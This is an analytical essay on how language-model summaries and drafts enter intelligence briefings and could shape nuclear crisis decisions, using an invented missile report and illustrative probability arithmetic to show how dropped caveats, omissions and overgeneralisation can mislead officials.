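# Language-model summaries and briefing drafts in crisis decision-making

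## How crisis briefings are written and where language models now take part

A crisis briefing is a short text or talk from which a senior official learns what has happened, what it probably means and how sure the experts are. The official rarely sees the underlying reports. Intelligence officers and staff aides select, condense and reword them, often several times, in a process called the briefing chain. Some of these officers and aides now use language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which generate text in response to written requests and can condense a hundred pages to one in seconds.

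The stakes are highest in nuclear decisions. One proposed protection is formal separation, a rule or design that keeps AI out of the systems and authority that control nuclear weapons. But a rule about launch systems does not cover the software aides use, so a president could insist on strict separation and still base a decision on a paragraph that a model drafted.

### From raw report to spoken briefing

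In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing as William Martin describes intelligence as a form of delegation, in which decision-makers hand over the work of collecting and interpreting information to a service that can do both. Collection produces the raw reports. For example, a case officer writes up what a recruited source heard, a satellite photographs a missile site, or an agency intercepts a call.

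An analyst then turns such reports into finished intelligence, a written and reviewed assessment for decision-makers. The best-documented American example is the President's Daily Brief (PDB), a daily set of short articles for the president and a small circle of senior officials. *What I Learned Writing for the President's Daily Brief*, Root's account of about 15 years at the CIA, describes one-page articles with tight deadlines and a conclusion in the first sentence. Authors had to decide when to stop reading, and their drafts could then go through more than five rounds of edits. Root advises private-sector writers that a client need not see all the homework. The supporting reports, the history and the intermediate steps of the reasoning make up most of what is cut at this stage.

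Staffs condense further for readers who have no time for the full set. In the White House, the duty officers of the Situation Room, the crisis centre, do some of this. Joplin Public Library's *The Situation Room*, a review of George Stephanopoulos's book on the subject, calls the centre "the best filter in the world". The State Department had its own digest, the Secretary's Morning Summary, from the mid-1970s until 2001. According to Treverton (2013), in *First Callers*, a history of the PDB under three presidents, the Morning Summary ran to six or seven pages, half of them short current items. It left out its sources to save space, and only a backup copy listed them.

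Treverton also gives the CIA's schedule for producing the President's Daily Brief (PDB) around 1995. The PDB staff met early in the morning of the day before delivery and gathered items from midmorning until late afternoon. By 8 p.m. a draft was ready for the head of analysis and the director of central intelligence. Editors worked through the night, and the book, which ran 9 to 12 pages in the Clinton years, was ready at 5:30 a.m. William Webster, who was director under George H. W. Bush, recalled reading the night draft just before bed, knowing that editors would keep revising it until 4 a.m. He tried to catch up with the changes during the car ride to the White House, so although he was responsible for the text, he saw its final version only shortly before the president did.

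The last step is the oral briefing. In the CIA's *A Day in the Life of a PDB Briefer*, an officer who briefs a cabinet secretary describes arriving at 2:30 a.m., choosing the day's papers by four, and studying them from five with the analysts who wrote them. The task amounts to mastering about 20 graduate-level essays in three hours and reducing them to a 15-minute talk, which leaves about 45 seconds per paper if all are mentioned. Briefers usually have expertise in only one or two regions, so on most topics they relay what others explained to them earlier that morning.

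Talking with the briefer can also restore a qualification that was left out of the document, but only if the briefer knows of it and something on the page prompts the official to ask. Robert Gates, deputy national security adviser to George H. W. Bush, remembered asking briefers why they thought something and whether they had any evidence for it. Treverton found that officials across three administrations valued the briefers at least as much as the document.

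These timings describe ordinary days, and some of them are decades old. The Cipher Brief's *The President's Daily Brief* reported that Tulsi Gabbard, as Director of National Intelligence, has since announced changes to how the PDB is put together. The process changes further in a crisis. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance* describes analysts who skip the formal steps when events move fast, pull from several sources as signals arrive and talk to policymakers directly. This means fewer people reword the report, but also that fewer people check it.

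### How a language model condenses a text

Generative models now do filtering and summarising that only people used to do. For this reason, Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, calls generative AI the first "cognitive technology" that the intelligence agencies have adopted. Current language models use a design called the transformer, which lets the program mathematically examine the relationships among all the words in a passage at once (*The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

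To get a summary, a user gives the model the source text (the documents to condense) and an instruction. The model computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come first. It picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text, and computes the probabilities again for the next position. For a summary of *n* words the whole procedure multiplies out to:

P(summary | source) = P(word 1 | source) × P(word 2 | source, word 1) × … × P(word *n* | source, all earlier words)

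The probabilities depend on billions of numerical settings that the developer adjusted before the model was put to use. The developer first adjusted them so that the model predicted the next word well across a very large body of writing, then so that its answers pleased human raters or passed automatic tests.

Fluency can be judged from the summary alone, but judging faithfulness, the degree to which the source text supports every statement in the summary, requires comparing the two texts. The source usually has a strong influence on which words the model finds probable, so much of the output is correct. The model's training also affects those probabilities. If articles about missile launchers on the move tend to mention warheads, "warheads" becomes a likely word in a sentence about launchers, whether or not the report being summarized mentions any. The basic generation process does not check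 completed sentences against the source. Developers can train models to be more careful, and users can add a separate check afterwards, but fluent prose is not evidence that either has worked. A tired human editor makes similar mistakes, but the model's are a particular problem because they read as smoothly as the rest of the summary.

### One report and three bad summaries of it

The following report is invented. Suppose it reaches a crisis staff on the morning of 4 March.

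1. Six mobile missile launchers left the garrison at Orlem between 02:00 and 03:00 today.
2. The time of departure comes from one human source, who heard it from a colleague.
3. A satellite image from 09:40 shows the launcher sheds at Orlem open and empty.
4. Cloud hid the country's two other missile garrisons, and their status is unknown.
5. The Orlem brigade has held a dispersal exercise in most recent years, usually in March.
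6. No source has reported warheads leaving the storage site.
7. An intercepted call refers to "the schedule" without further detail.
8. We judge that the launchers are likely taking part in an exercise.
9. We have low confidence in this judgement, which rests on past practice and thin reporting.
10. One agency dissents and sees a roughly even chance of preparation for combat.

A caveat is a statement that limits a claim, such as a note that the claim rests on a single source (line 2 of this report), has a narrow scope (line 4), is held with low confidence (line 9) or has drawn a dissent (line 10).

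In the summary "Six missile launchers have left Orlem with their warheads," the claim about the warheads is a hallucination, a statement by a model that its source text or the facts do not support. An editor can find this one by checking line 6 of the report, which covers the warheads, but has no way to detect it without the report.

The fault in "Six missile launchers have left Orlem, likely for an exercise" is harder to detect. The source supports every word, so the sentence would pass a test of faithfulness. Its fault is omission, which means leaving out something in the source that would matter to the decision. It leaves out the assessment's low confidence and the dissent, so an official who reads only this sentence will not learn that one agency considers preparation for combat about as likely as not.

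The third summary reads, "The country is dispersing its missile forces, likely for an exercise." The source text described only six launchers from one garrison. This error is called overgeneralisation, which means restating a finding more broadly than the source text supports. Missing it in a nuclear crisis is serious, because a single brigade on its spring exercise and a general dispersal call for very different responses. It is also easy to miss, because the summary broadens a term rather than inventing a fact.

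A ten-word summary of a ten-line report must leave out most of it. Whether an omission is harmful depends on what the reader has to decide, and a model given only the report and the word "summarise" has no information about that decision.

### The American standard for analysts

American intelligence agencies have written rules for their analysis. National Intelligence University recounts that the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it, and that Congress responded to that estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 with a 2004 law requiring reviewers to check whether intelligence products "properly caveat" their judgements. The current rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The directive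 replaced a 2007 version and has had technical amendments since.

Analysts should identify the sources behind their judgements and describe whatever affects the quality of that sourcing, including the age of the information, the source's access, the source's possible motives or biases, and possible deception by an adversary. They should distinguish reported information from their own assumptions and judgements. They should also tell the reader when two agencies differ significantly.

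ICD 203 distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which people mix up in everyday speech. Likelihood is how probable an event is, such as whether the launchers are on exercise. Confidence is how well supported the judgement is, given the quantity and quality of the evidence and the analyst's understanding of the subject. Words that express either one are called estimative language. For likelihood, analysts must choose from one of two fixed sets of terms.

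| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

So "likely" in the invented report means there is still a chance of between one in five and nearly one in two that the launchers are out for some reason other than an exercise.

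Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, since readers confuse the two. A one-sentence summary of the Orlem judgement can therefore include "likely" or "low confidence" but not both, so an honest summary needs at least two sentences. ICD 203 also calls for a clear main message up front, which is sensible for busy readers but means that anyone who shortens the text from the bottom will tend to cut the qualifications first.

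Analysts may not follow the table closely. A veteran editor writing in The Cipher Brief, an online publication on national security, recalls that only "a tiny percentage" of thousands of assessments used it, and complains that it makes analysts draw overly fine distinctions, in steps of five percentage points. Most of the bands are wider than that, up to 25 points. The same editor says that analysts write "likely" and "unlikely" all the time, but they seem not to attach the table's numbers to the words. This is one person's memory, but if it is typical, a model that replaces "likely" with "very likely" is changing a word for which the human writer may not have had an exact value in mind.

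ICD 203 binds only the intelligence agencies and any other offices that the president or agency heads designate as part of them. An aide elsewhere who shortens a finished assessment to three lines for a minister or a general appears to work outside the directive. Even the agencies apply the standards to fit the production timeline, which is short in a crisis.

### What the agencies were using by late 2026

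Cautious managers first allowed generative AI for summarising. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, describes managers who banned generative AI or limited it to narrow tasks "such as document summarization". The CIA has since gone further. On 9 April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time and had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year.

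The rest of the speech was about plans. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* quotes Ellis as saying that AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms will "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards", though they "won't do the thinking" for analysts. Key judgements are the main conclusions of an assessment, which senior readers are most likely to see. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that Ellis expects the coworkers to be in all the analytic platforms within two years and officers to manage whole teams of AI agents within a decade.

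Semafor's headline goes further than Government Executive, which reported that AI generated the document but not how much work people did before or after. Neither outlet identifies the document's subject or readers, or makes clear whether it was finished intelligence, since "intelligence report" can also mean a write-up of raw information. Officials differ about how far the technology has come. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser to Army intelligence, as saying in November 2026 that automated analysis in the intelligence community "doesn't exist today", though he allowed that AI speeds up research and the querying of data. His claim is compatible with the account of an AI-generated report if a model can draft a judgement without having done the analysis behind it, which is a fair description of the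 risk.

The Pentagon's tools have many more users. GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and a potential audience of more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model on 31 August 2026. The portal handles sensitive but unclassified data, and ChatGPT's role there is document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. *Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can* (Hale, 2026) put the number of users at 1.5 million in June 2026 and reported that Pentagon officials were boasting of using it to generate reports to Congress.

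The report to Congress shows that officials are willing to send senior readers text drafted by a model, and this habit probably spreads to other documents, though such a report is very different from a page that a commander needs by eight in the morning. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an anonymous official who tells staff that anyone bringing a product that has not been through AI at least once "don't get to come into my office". Another official, also anonymous, warned against overselling and said that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems.

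The main case of classified use in an actual war is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that military staffs use in targeting. During the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to press reports cited in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The Pentagon's own data show 13,000 strikes over 38 days. Officials have since described removing Claude from Maven, which confirms that it was there, but the target figure rests on press reports. A ranked target list resembles a briefing in that a commander acts on a condensed product, but these figures do not show how often Claude summarised reports for senior officers, or how well.

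Claude's place there did not last. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" and then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district judge ruled the designation illegal in August, but a second case was still before an appeals court in September. The department had already increased the number of suppliers for its most highly classified networks from one to eight on 1 May. By 10 September, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He told reporters that all the Maven work had moved months earlier. The rest was due to move by the end of that month.

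Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster. But when a crisis staff switches models, an editor who has learned over months where one model tends to go wrong must start again with the next. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires adoption of new frontier models within 30 days of release, and Kane and Chaudhry object that the department has not expanded its capacity to evaluate them at a matching pace.

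### The case for adoption

People who want wider use of language models in briefing argue first that the agencies collect far more than analysts can read, and that reports nobody opens are left out entirely. Aspen Institute (2024) writes of "exponentially growing volumes of data" and concludes that the agencies must reach an advanced level with AI or "risk obsolescence and irrelevance". In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues that the pace of technology is raising the pressure for radical change if the agencies are to meet their customers' demands. The article sets out six forms of "software-defined intelligence", with investments and policy changes to bring them about, and warns that without change the intelligence community may be obsolete "before it knows it".

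The most relevant argument for using AI in a crisis is speed. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, argues that teams of people and AI systems respond more effectively when a situation demands rapid adaptation. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that this does not go far enough, because speeding up the old sequence of collection, analysis and dissemination preserves a structure that dates from a time when information was scarce.

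Ellis called AI vital to keeping an intelligence lead over China. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), CIA director John Ratcliffe said the agency would take "smart risks" and correct course as it went, because "a risk-free approach to emerging technology" does not exist. He added that good intelligence will always need good judgement and that only people can decide which path to follow.

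The case for using models is stronger than critics sometimes allow, because the alternative is the human briefing chain, where source lists are missing and the director reads changes in the car. Officials are better off with a model if it drops fewer caveats than a briefer who has three hours for 20 papers, but none of these advocates offers measurements to show whether it does.

One weakness in the argument from speed is that drafting was never the only slow step. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It* points out that an analyst may get machine-generated correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, someone to validate the sources and a superior to approve the product. It also lists standards for AI-generated text in finished intelligence as an open question. Edmondson, a senior analyst in naval intelligence,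 adds in *Judgment Under Tempo* that platforms that reward speed and legibility can wear down analysts' restraint, and that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error. When drafts arrive in seconds during a crisis, most of the time left to save is time people spend checking the sources and arguing about the wording.

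## Theory and expert analysis of how a summary can steer a nuclear decision

Long before language models, March and Simon described in *Organizations* (1993, first published in 1958) what a reader loses when a conclusion arrives without its evidence. They called the process uncertainty absorption. It happens when someone draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes up the inference without the evidence. People further up have nothing to check the inference against, so they treat it as a fact and don't learn of the doubts held by the person who drew it.

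In the invented Orlem report, the analyst knows that the time of departure is hearsay from one source, but a minister who reads "six launchers left between two and three this morning" does not, and the wording gives the minister no reason to question the time.

A summary can steer a decision even in an organisation that works well. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) restates March and Simon's premise that attention and memory are limited. No one person can take in everything relevant, so organisations break problems into pieces and give different people different information. Martin likewise says that decision-makers delegate to an intelligence service "in order to reduce uncertainty". An agency can do that by finding out more, but it can also make a report look more certain by leaving out its doubts, and a reader in a hurry can't easily tell which it has done. When an analyst then passes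 part of the work to a language model, the work is delegated again, and the decision-maker may not know.

Whoever summarises information for a decision-maker gains influence. Nautilus Institute's *Gatekeepers, Intermediaries, and the Attention Deficit* cites earlier versions of this idea. Anthony Downs, who studied bureaucracies, observed that the longer messages are, the fewer people an official can hear from. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that editors and filters gain power when information is plentiful and attention is scarce. *Uncertainty, Social Location and Influence in Decision Making*, a study of administrative and technical decisions, found that people who bring outside information into an organisation have more influence when uncertainty is greater. Few situations an organisation faces are more uncertain than a nuclear crisis. But the study measured the influence of people,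 whom colleagues can question, and a drafted paragraph may not work the same way.

Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues (2019), in *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations*, report that *Organizations* was once voted the seventh most influential management book of the twentieth century, but that critics find it too general and some of its propositions obvious. The book grew out of the industrial world of the 1950s. Its theory gives good reason to expect that doubts within a crisis staff will get lost as information passes upward, but it doesn't predict how many will be lost or whether losing them changes what anyone does.

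The losses may matter more in nuclear policy than in most fields. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) reports that when a committee of the US National Academies asked officials how they use risk analysis in nuclear decisions, one common answer was "intelligence-informed leadership judgment". Leaders take in the intelligence and then use their judgement, without necessarily having a wider formal analysis to compare it with. The committee added that the intelligence itself is limited, because the agencies assess adversaries but do not analyse how those adversaries interact with American plans. An assessment of Orlem, for example, would probably not cover whether an American bomber flight the day before had prompted the launchers to move.

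### Selection, wording and order

A summary can change an official's understanding of events through what it includes, its wording and what it puts first. An editor needs different things to catch a fault in each of these.

Selection begins before the model writes anything, because a person or a search tool has to choose which documents it receives. If it received only three lines of the Orlem report, stating that the launchers left, that their sheds are empty and that an intercepted call mentioned "the schedule", a faithful summary would be alarming. If it instead received the lines about the departure, the brigade's habit of exercising in March and the absence of any report of moving warheads, an equally faithful summary would be calm. An editor would need the documents the model did not receive to find the problem, because either summary would match the ones it did.

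Analysts cut some of their reasoning, including the alternative hypotheses they considered and the source biases they weighed. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, these "do not travel with the document". A model that works from finished intelligence can't restore a hypothesis that nobody wrote down.

Ordinary verbs, like hedges, can change what a reader infers from a summary. If launchers "left" a garrison, the reader learns only that they moved. If they "dispersed", the reader will suppose that someone wanted to protect them from attack, and if they "deployed", that someone may want to use them. A model choosing the most likely next word may pick any of the three. Pfaff adds that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. If so, tone can partly substitute for evidence in persuading a reader, even when each word is defensible. An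 editor can catch bad wording if they have the source text and enough time to compare it with the summary.

Order is the hardest to fault. Compare these two sentences:

- The Orlem brigade usually exercises in March, and six of its launchers left last night, though one agency sees a roughly even chance of preparation for combat.
- One agency sees a roughly even chance that the six launchers which left Orlem last night are preparing for combat, though the brigade usually exercises in March.

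One summary sentence may mention an exercise first and combat preparation second, while another gives the same facts in the reverse order. An aide who has room for only half a sentence will keep the exercise from the first and the combat preparation from the second. Which fact should come first depends on what the official has to decide that morning and which mistake would be worse, so comparing the summaries with the source can't settle it.

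### An example with illustrative numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much it could matter if a summary drops a hedge. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates of a real crisis.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival is preparing an attack. Then a report of suspicious activity arrives. What matters is how much more often such a report would turn up if the rival were preparing an attack than if it were not. This is the likelihood ratio:

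likelihood ratio = P(report | preparing) ÷ P(report | not preparing)

A hedged report from a single source is weak evidence. Perhaps it would turn up 40% of the time if the rival were preparing and 20% of the time anyway, for a ratio of 2. The official then updates the odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

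The odds start at 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Doubling them gives 0.105, a probability of about 9.5%, so the official is only a little more worried than before.

Now suppose someone has removed the hedges. The official reads a flat statement and assumes that such a report would appear only 4% of the time if nothing were going on. The ratio is now 10, the odds are about 0.53, and the probability is about 34%. If the official has privately decided to raise the alert level at 25%, they will raise it after reading the stripped version but not the hedged one, even though nobody invented a fact.

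Losing the source list can have nearly the same effect. If the hedged report appears in three papers that omit its source, an official who takes them for three independent reports will multiply by 2 three times.

| What the official thinks has arrived | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack preparations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1 | 5% |
| One hedged report | 2 | 9.5% |
| Three independent hedged reports, in fact the same one | 8 | 30% |
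| One firm report, in fact hedged | 10 | 34% |

Missing hedges can also make an official too calm. Suppose that in a tenser week the official starts at 50% and receives a hedged report that the activity is only an exercise. If the official gives the report a likelihood ratio of one half, the probability falls to 33% and the alert stays in force. If the hedges are missing and the official gives the same report a ratio of one tenth, the probability falls to 9% and the alert ends. The main judgement in the Orlem report was reassuring, so the danger of a summary without its hedges is mostly that it would make officials complacent.

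The example simplifies how officials decide. They don't do this arithmetic, and few would commit themselves to a threshold. The result also depends on the ratio of 10. The alert goes up only if the official reads the stripped report as having a ratio above about 6.3. At a ratio of 5, the probability would be 21% and the alert would not go up. The example therefore shows that lost hedges can be enough to change a decision, but not how strongly real readers react to them. Experiments with civilian readers do find that the wording of a summary shifts judgements.

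An experienced official might also expect staff to strip hedges, and so discount every report. That helps with weak reports, but the official will then underrate solid ones, because the two look identical on the page.

How often would a hedge get lost? Suppose the report passes through four hands, and each person keeps a given caveat with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The caveat reaches the official with probability

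0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

Although each person has done a fairly good job, the official gets the stripped version more often than the hedged one. The Orlem report has four caveats, and if each survives independently, all four reach the official only about 3% of the time. In real staffs the steps aren't independent, since an editor who knows the reader cares about dissents will tend to keep them all. The figures show how quickly small losses add up in a long chain, whether people or models cause them.

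### What the rules on human control cover

Most of the promises governments have made about AI and nuclear weapons concern the decision to launch and the steps that carry it out. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must make that decision. Shanahan (2025), a retired American lieutenant general, calls the consensus encouraging but nonbinding in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, an article for the Arms Control Association.

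The US Congress included a statement of policy in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires a deliberate human act. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had gone a little further by committing to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping AI subordinate to human authority.

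Officials have little to help them apply these principles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which followed a workshop with 30 specialists, reported that four of the five major nuclear powers had made political statements in favour of human control but had not agreed on what it means in practice. The participants knew of no American guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to put AI into nuclear command systems.

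Everyone could follow these rules and still act on a false briefing. A model could draft, and an aide approve, a text containing the false statement that "the country is dispersing its missile forces". A national security adviser could read it at seven in the morning and tell the president at eight, and the president could put bombers on alert at nine. Because a person gave the order and other people authenticated it and carried it out, everyone would have complied with the American statute and with the understanding between Biden and Xi.

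In a 2022 United Nations working paper, France, Britain and the United States promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" comes closest to covering this case, but the paper does not mention AI. Shanahan notes that an early draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI contained the same language, and that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Even a strict reading of the promise might not cover the adviser's paragraph, because people requested it and passed it on, so there was human involvement, and because nobody has defined which actions are "critical" to informing a president.

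American military doctrine lists five functions of nuclear command and control: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Situation monitoring includes assessing and disseminating information on "worldwide events of interest", which covers much of what goes into a daily briefing. By this definition, briefing the president is already part of nuclear command and control. In practice, however, the protections concentrate on launch authority and dedicated systems, which do not include the program an aide uses to shorten a cable.

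In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) raise the concern that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient", because new technologies can make the information on which people decide less reliable. They interviewed 32 experts and do not present the result as a consensus. Their concern covers much more than summaries, including deliberate deception by an adversary.

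### Minutes and days

Shanahan points out that a leader deciding whether to use nuclear weapons may have minutes, if the question is whether to launch on warning of an incoming attack, or may have days or weeks. The opportunities for a language model to influence the decision are very different in the two cases.

When missiles are already on their way, a nuclear decision involves hardly any prose, because they would arrive before anyone could edit a one-page summary. Infrared and radar sensors detect the launch, and their processing is already highly automated, as Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability at the Joint Staff, explains in a background paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The president can consult the "Black Book", a binder of reference material for time-critical nuclear decisions. Orders go to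 the forces as Emergency Action Messages in a fixed format. Other kinds of AI may well enter this sequence, for instance to combine sensor data. Long thinks the risk of a false alarm from such a system is probably modest compared with the risk from today's semi-automated one.

In a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, officials rely on many reports and briefings over several days to judge what the adversary wants. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, in another paper in the same Federation of American Scientists publication, attributes the danger of such crises more to misperception, poor communication and organisational failings than to the bomb itself. A text that exaggerates a military movement or leaves out a dissenting view can contribute to all three.

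Briefings read during a slow crisis can also affect a later decision made in minutes. Suppose the warning system reports a launch, and that such a signal is 20 times as likely during a real attack as during a false alarm. To simplify, suppose also that the week's briefings alone determine the official's starting estimate. An official who had read the hedged report would go from a 9.5% chance of a real attack to 68%, while one who had read the stripped report would go from 34% to 91%. These numbers are again only illustrative, but keeping generated text out of the warning system would probably not keep it from influencing the decision, because the official's starting estimate would still reflect the earlier briefings.

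Participants in the Federation's 2025 workshop were less worried about AI outputs that people can validate and use without time pressure. This seems right for a single document. A crisis lasting several days gives staff more time but also many more documents, so they may have no more time for each one. Validation also requires the source text, which is often missing by the later steps of the briefing chain.

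### The argument that advisory tools lead into nuclear decisions

Shanahan makes the fullest case that AI can influence nuclear use from outside the nuclear systems. Shanahan writes that large language models arguably pose "a more immediate and underestimated risk" than more obvious uses of AI, because their outputs can enter broader assessments that inform nuclear planning, sometimes without attribution. In a crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence, so Shanahan wants leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options.

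Part of this argument depends on the quality of the models. In September 2025 Shanahan judged them "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis in support of nuclear decisions. Models have become much more capable since then, so that judgement needs to be retested on current ones. The argument about unnoticed influence applies even if the models are good. A good model that omits one important caveat in a thousand pages could be more dangerous than a poor one, because its readers will have stopped checking for omissions.

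Disclosing a model's use takes little effort and would at least let an official ask questions, but it becomes less useful as more papers involve a model. If nearly every paper has passed through one, as at least one Pentagon official already demands of staff, readers learn almost nothing from a label. It would be more useful to know what the model did, such as condensing twelve reports, and whether someone compared the result with the originals.

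The Federation of American Scientists held a second roundtable in February 2026, with more than 60 people. Participants thought that AI in research might be among the less risky uses, but that decision-making support could present "extreme risks" because it might bring about a catastrophe automatically. That reasoning fits systems that recommend or trigger strikes better than it fits briefing drafts, which automate nothing. A briefing draft is dangerous because it can persuade a person who remains entirely in control. The Federation's own advice, to specify the function, the system and the human role before judging the risk, is better than treating all decision-making support as one category.

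Long's paper imagines decision aids developing in steps from the Black Book. The same information first moves to a tablet, then gains three-dimensional displays, then links to databases. In later versions the software offers information that the president seems to want but hasn't asked for, and eventually it recommends courses of action with pros and cons. Long thinks each step may be reasonable but probably moves towards the risky end of the scale. A summarising tool has no obvious place on this scale. Although it looks more modest than an interactive Black Book, it changes the information itself, while the early steps change only how the information is presented.

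The Federation also recommends "firebreaks", so that a tool introduced for support work cannot drift into more sensitive functions without new review, testing and authorisation. A summarising tool can take on a new function without any change to the tool itself. An officer may use the same software and the same instruction on maintenance reports in January and on reports of missile movements in March. A firebreak that depends on which program the officer uses would not be triggered by this change, so one that depends on who will read the summary might work better.

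None of these publications documents a case in which generated text altered a nuclear decision. They rely on an understanding of how staffs work and on the judgement of experienced people, many of whom know classified systems they can't describe. This is enough to justify looking for the effect, but not to estimate its size.

One panellist in 2026 said that delay can calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels gives both sides time for restraint. Participants in the earlier workshop worried that quick analysis might encourage quick decisions, even when people adopt it to gain time. Faster drafting could give staff more time to check the work, or it could lead the leader to decide sooner.

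### The argument for AI as one input among several

*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) is a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Peters agrees that people must keep authority over nuclear use, but wants the Pentagon to use AI, including language models, to estimate how an adversary would react to American options. Commanders would treat the estimate as "a single input". Peters concludes that if a model predicts such reactions better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

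In a hypothetical example from Peters, the United States destroys a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that China does nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam, and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii.

Under the intelligence community's table of terms, the model's 68% for conventional attacks is "likely" and its combined 12% for a nuclear strike is "very unlikely". A one-line summary could correctly read, "China would likely respond with conventional attacks." An official who read only that summary would not see the 12% chance of a nuclear strike on American territory. The case for such a model therefore depends on how its results are written up, which Peters's proposal does not cover.

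The argument's condition that the model be calibrated is also hard to check. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove right. Measuring it requires many outcomes, and there are no records of nuclear exchanges to score a model against. Human experts have the same problem, which is a fair point in Peters's favour, and a model at least gives explicit numbers that others can examine and test on smaller crises. But "68%" looks more like the product of measurement than an expert's "I think they'd hit the bases" does.

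The word "single" also matters, because several inputs protect a commander only if their errors are at least partly independent. If the prediction model and the morning's briefing both draw on the same condensed assessment, their agreement is one report counted several times, as in the table's third row. To detect this, someone would have to trace each input to its origins, but the source list is among the first things a staff leaves out.

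### The argument that human staffs distort already

In *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024), William Caballero and Phillip Jenkins of the Air Force Institute of Technology warn that hallucinations in summaries "may be catastrophic" if those summaries inform senior decisions during armed conflict. They still want defence organisations to use models for summarising throughout their work, but are much more sceptical about using them for strategic planning.

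Their reason is that many defence offices exist to gather information, distil it and send it to the next level, which is slow when people do all of the work. They cite an Air Force case in which a model took 10 minutes to do a task that normally takes days of work. They also propose comparing the errors that models introduce with those from "transmission chaining", the repeated passing on of information through a large organisation. Most of this debate lacks that comparison.

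Concern about human staffs predates language models. The Institute for Defense Analyses published Webb's *Individual and Organizational Forces Influencing the Interpretation of Indicators* in 1969, and the American estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002 was wrong even though no language model was involved.

In the invented four-step chain, a caveat reaches the final page 41% of the time. A model that goes straight from the reports to the final page would only have to exceed that rate to do better, which is a low standard. If the staff instead adds the model as a fifth step that is as careful as the others, the rate falls to 33%. The effect on caveats therefore depends heavily on whether a model replaces steps or adds another, and the agencies' plans for AI "coworkers" that edit and compare drafts sound more like adding another.

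A second difference is that people make different mistakes from one another. Suppose an official reads three papers on the same event from separate staffs, each of which includes the caveat 41% of the time. If the staffs err independently, the chance that at least one paper includes it is 79%. If all three rely on one model, and the caveat appears in all of the papers or none, the chance stays at 41%. Human staffs share habits and prejudices too, so their figure would fall between the two. Still, using one model in many offices could remove some of the variety that now lets a reader notice a discrepancy.

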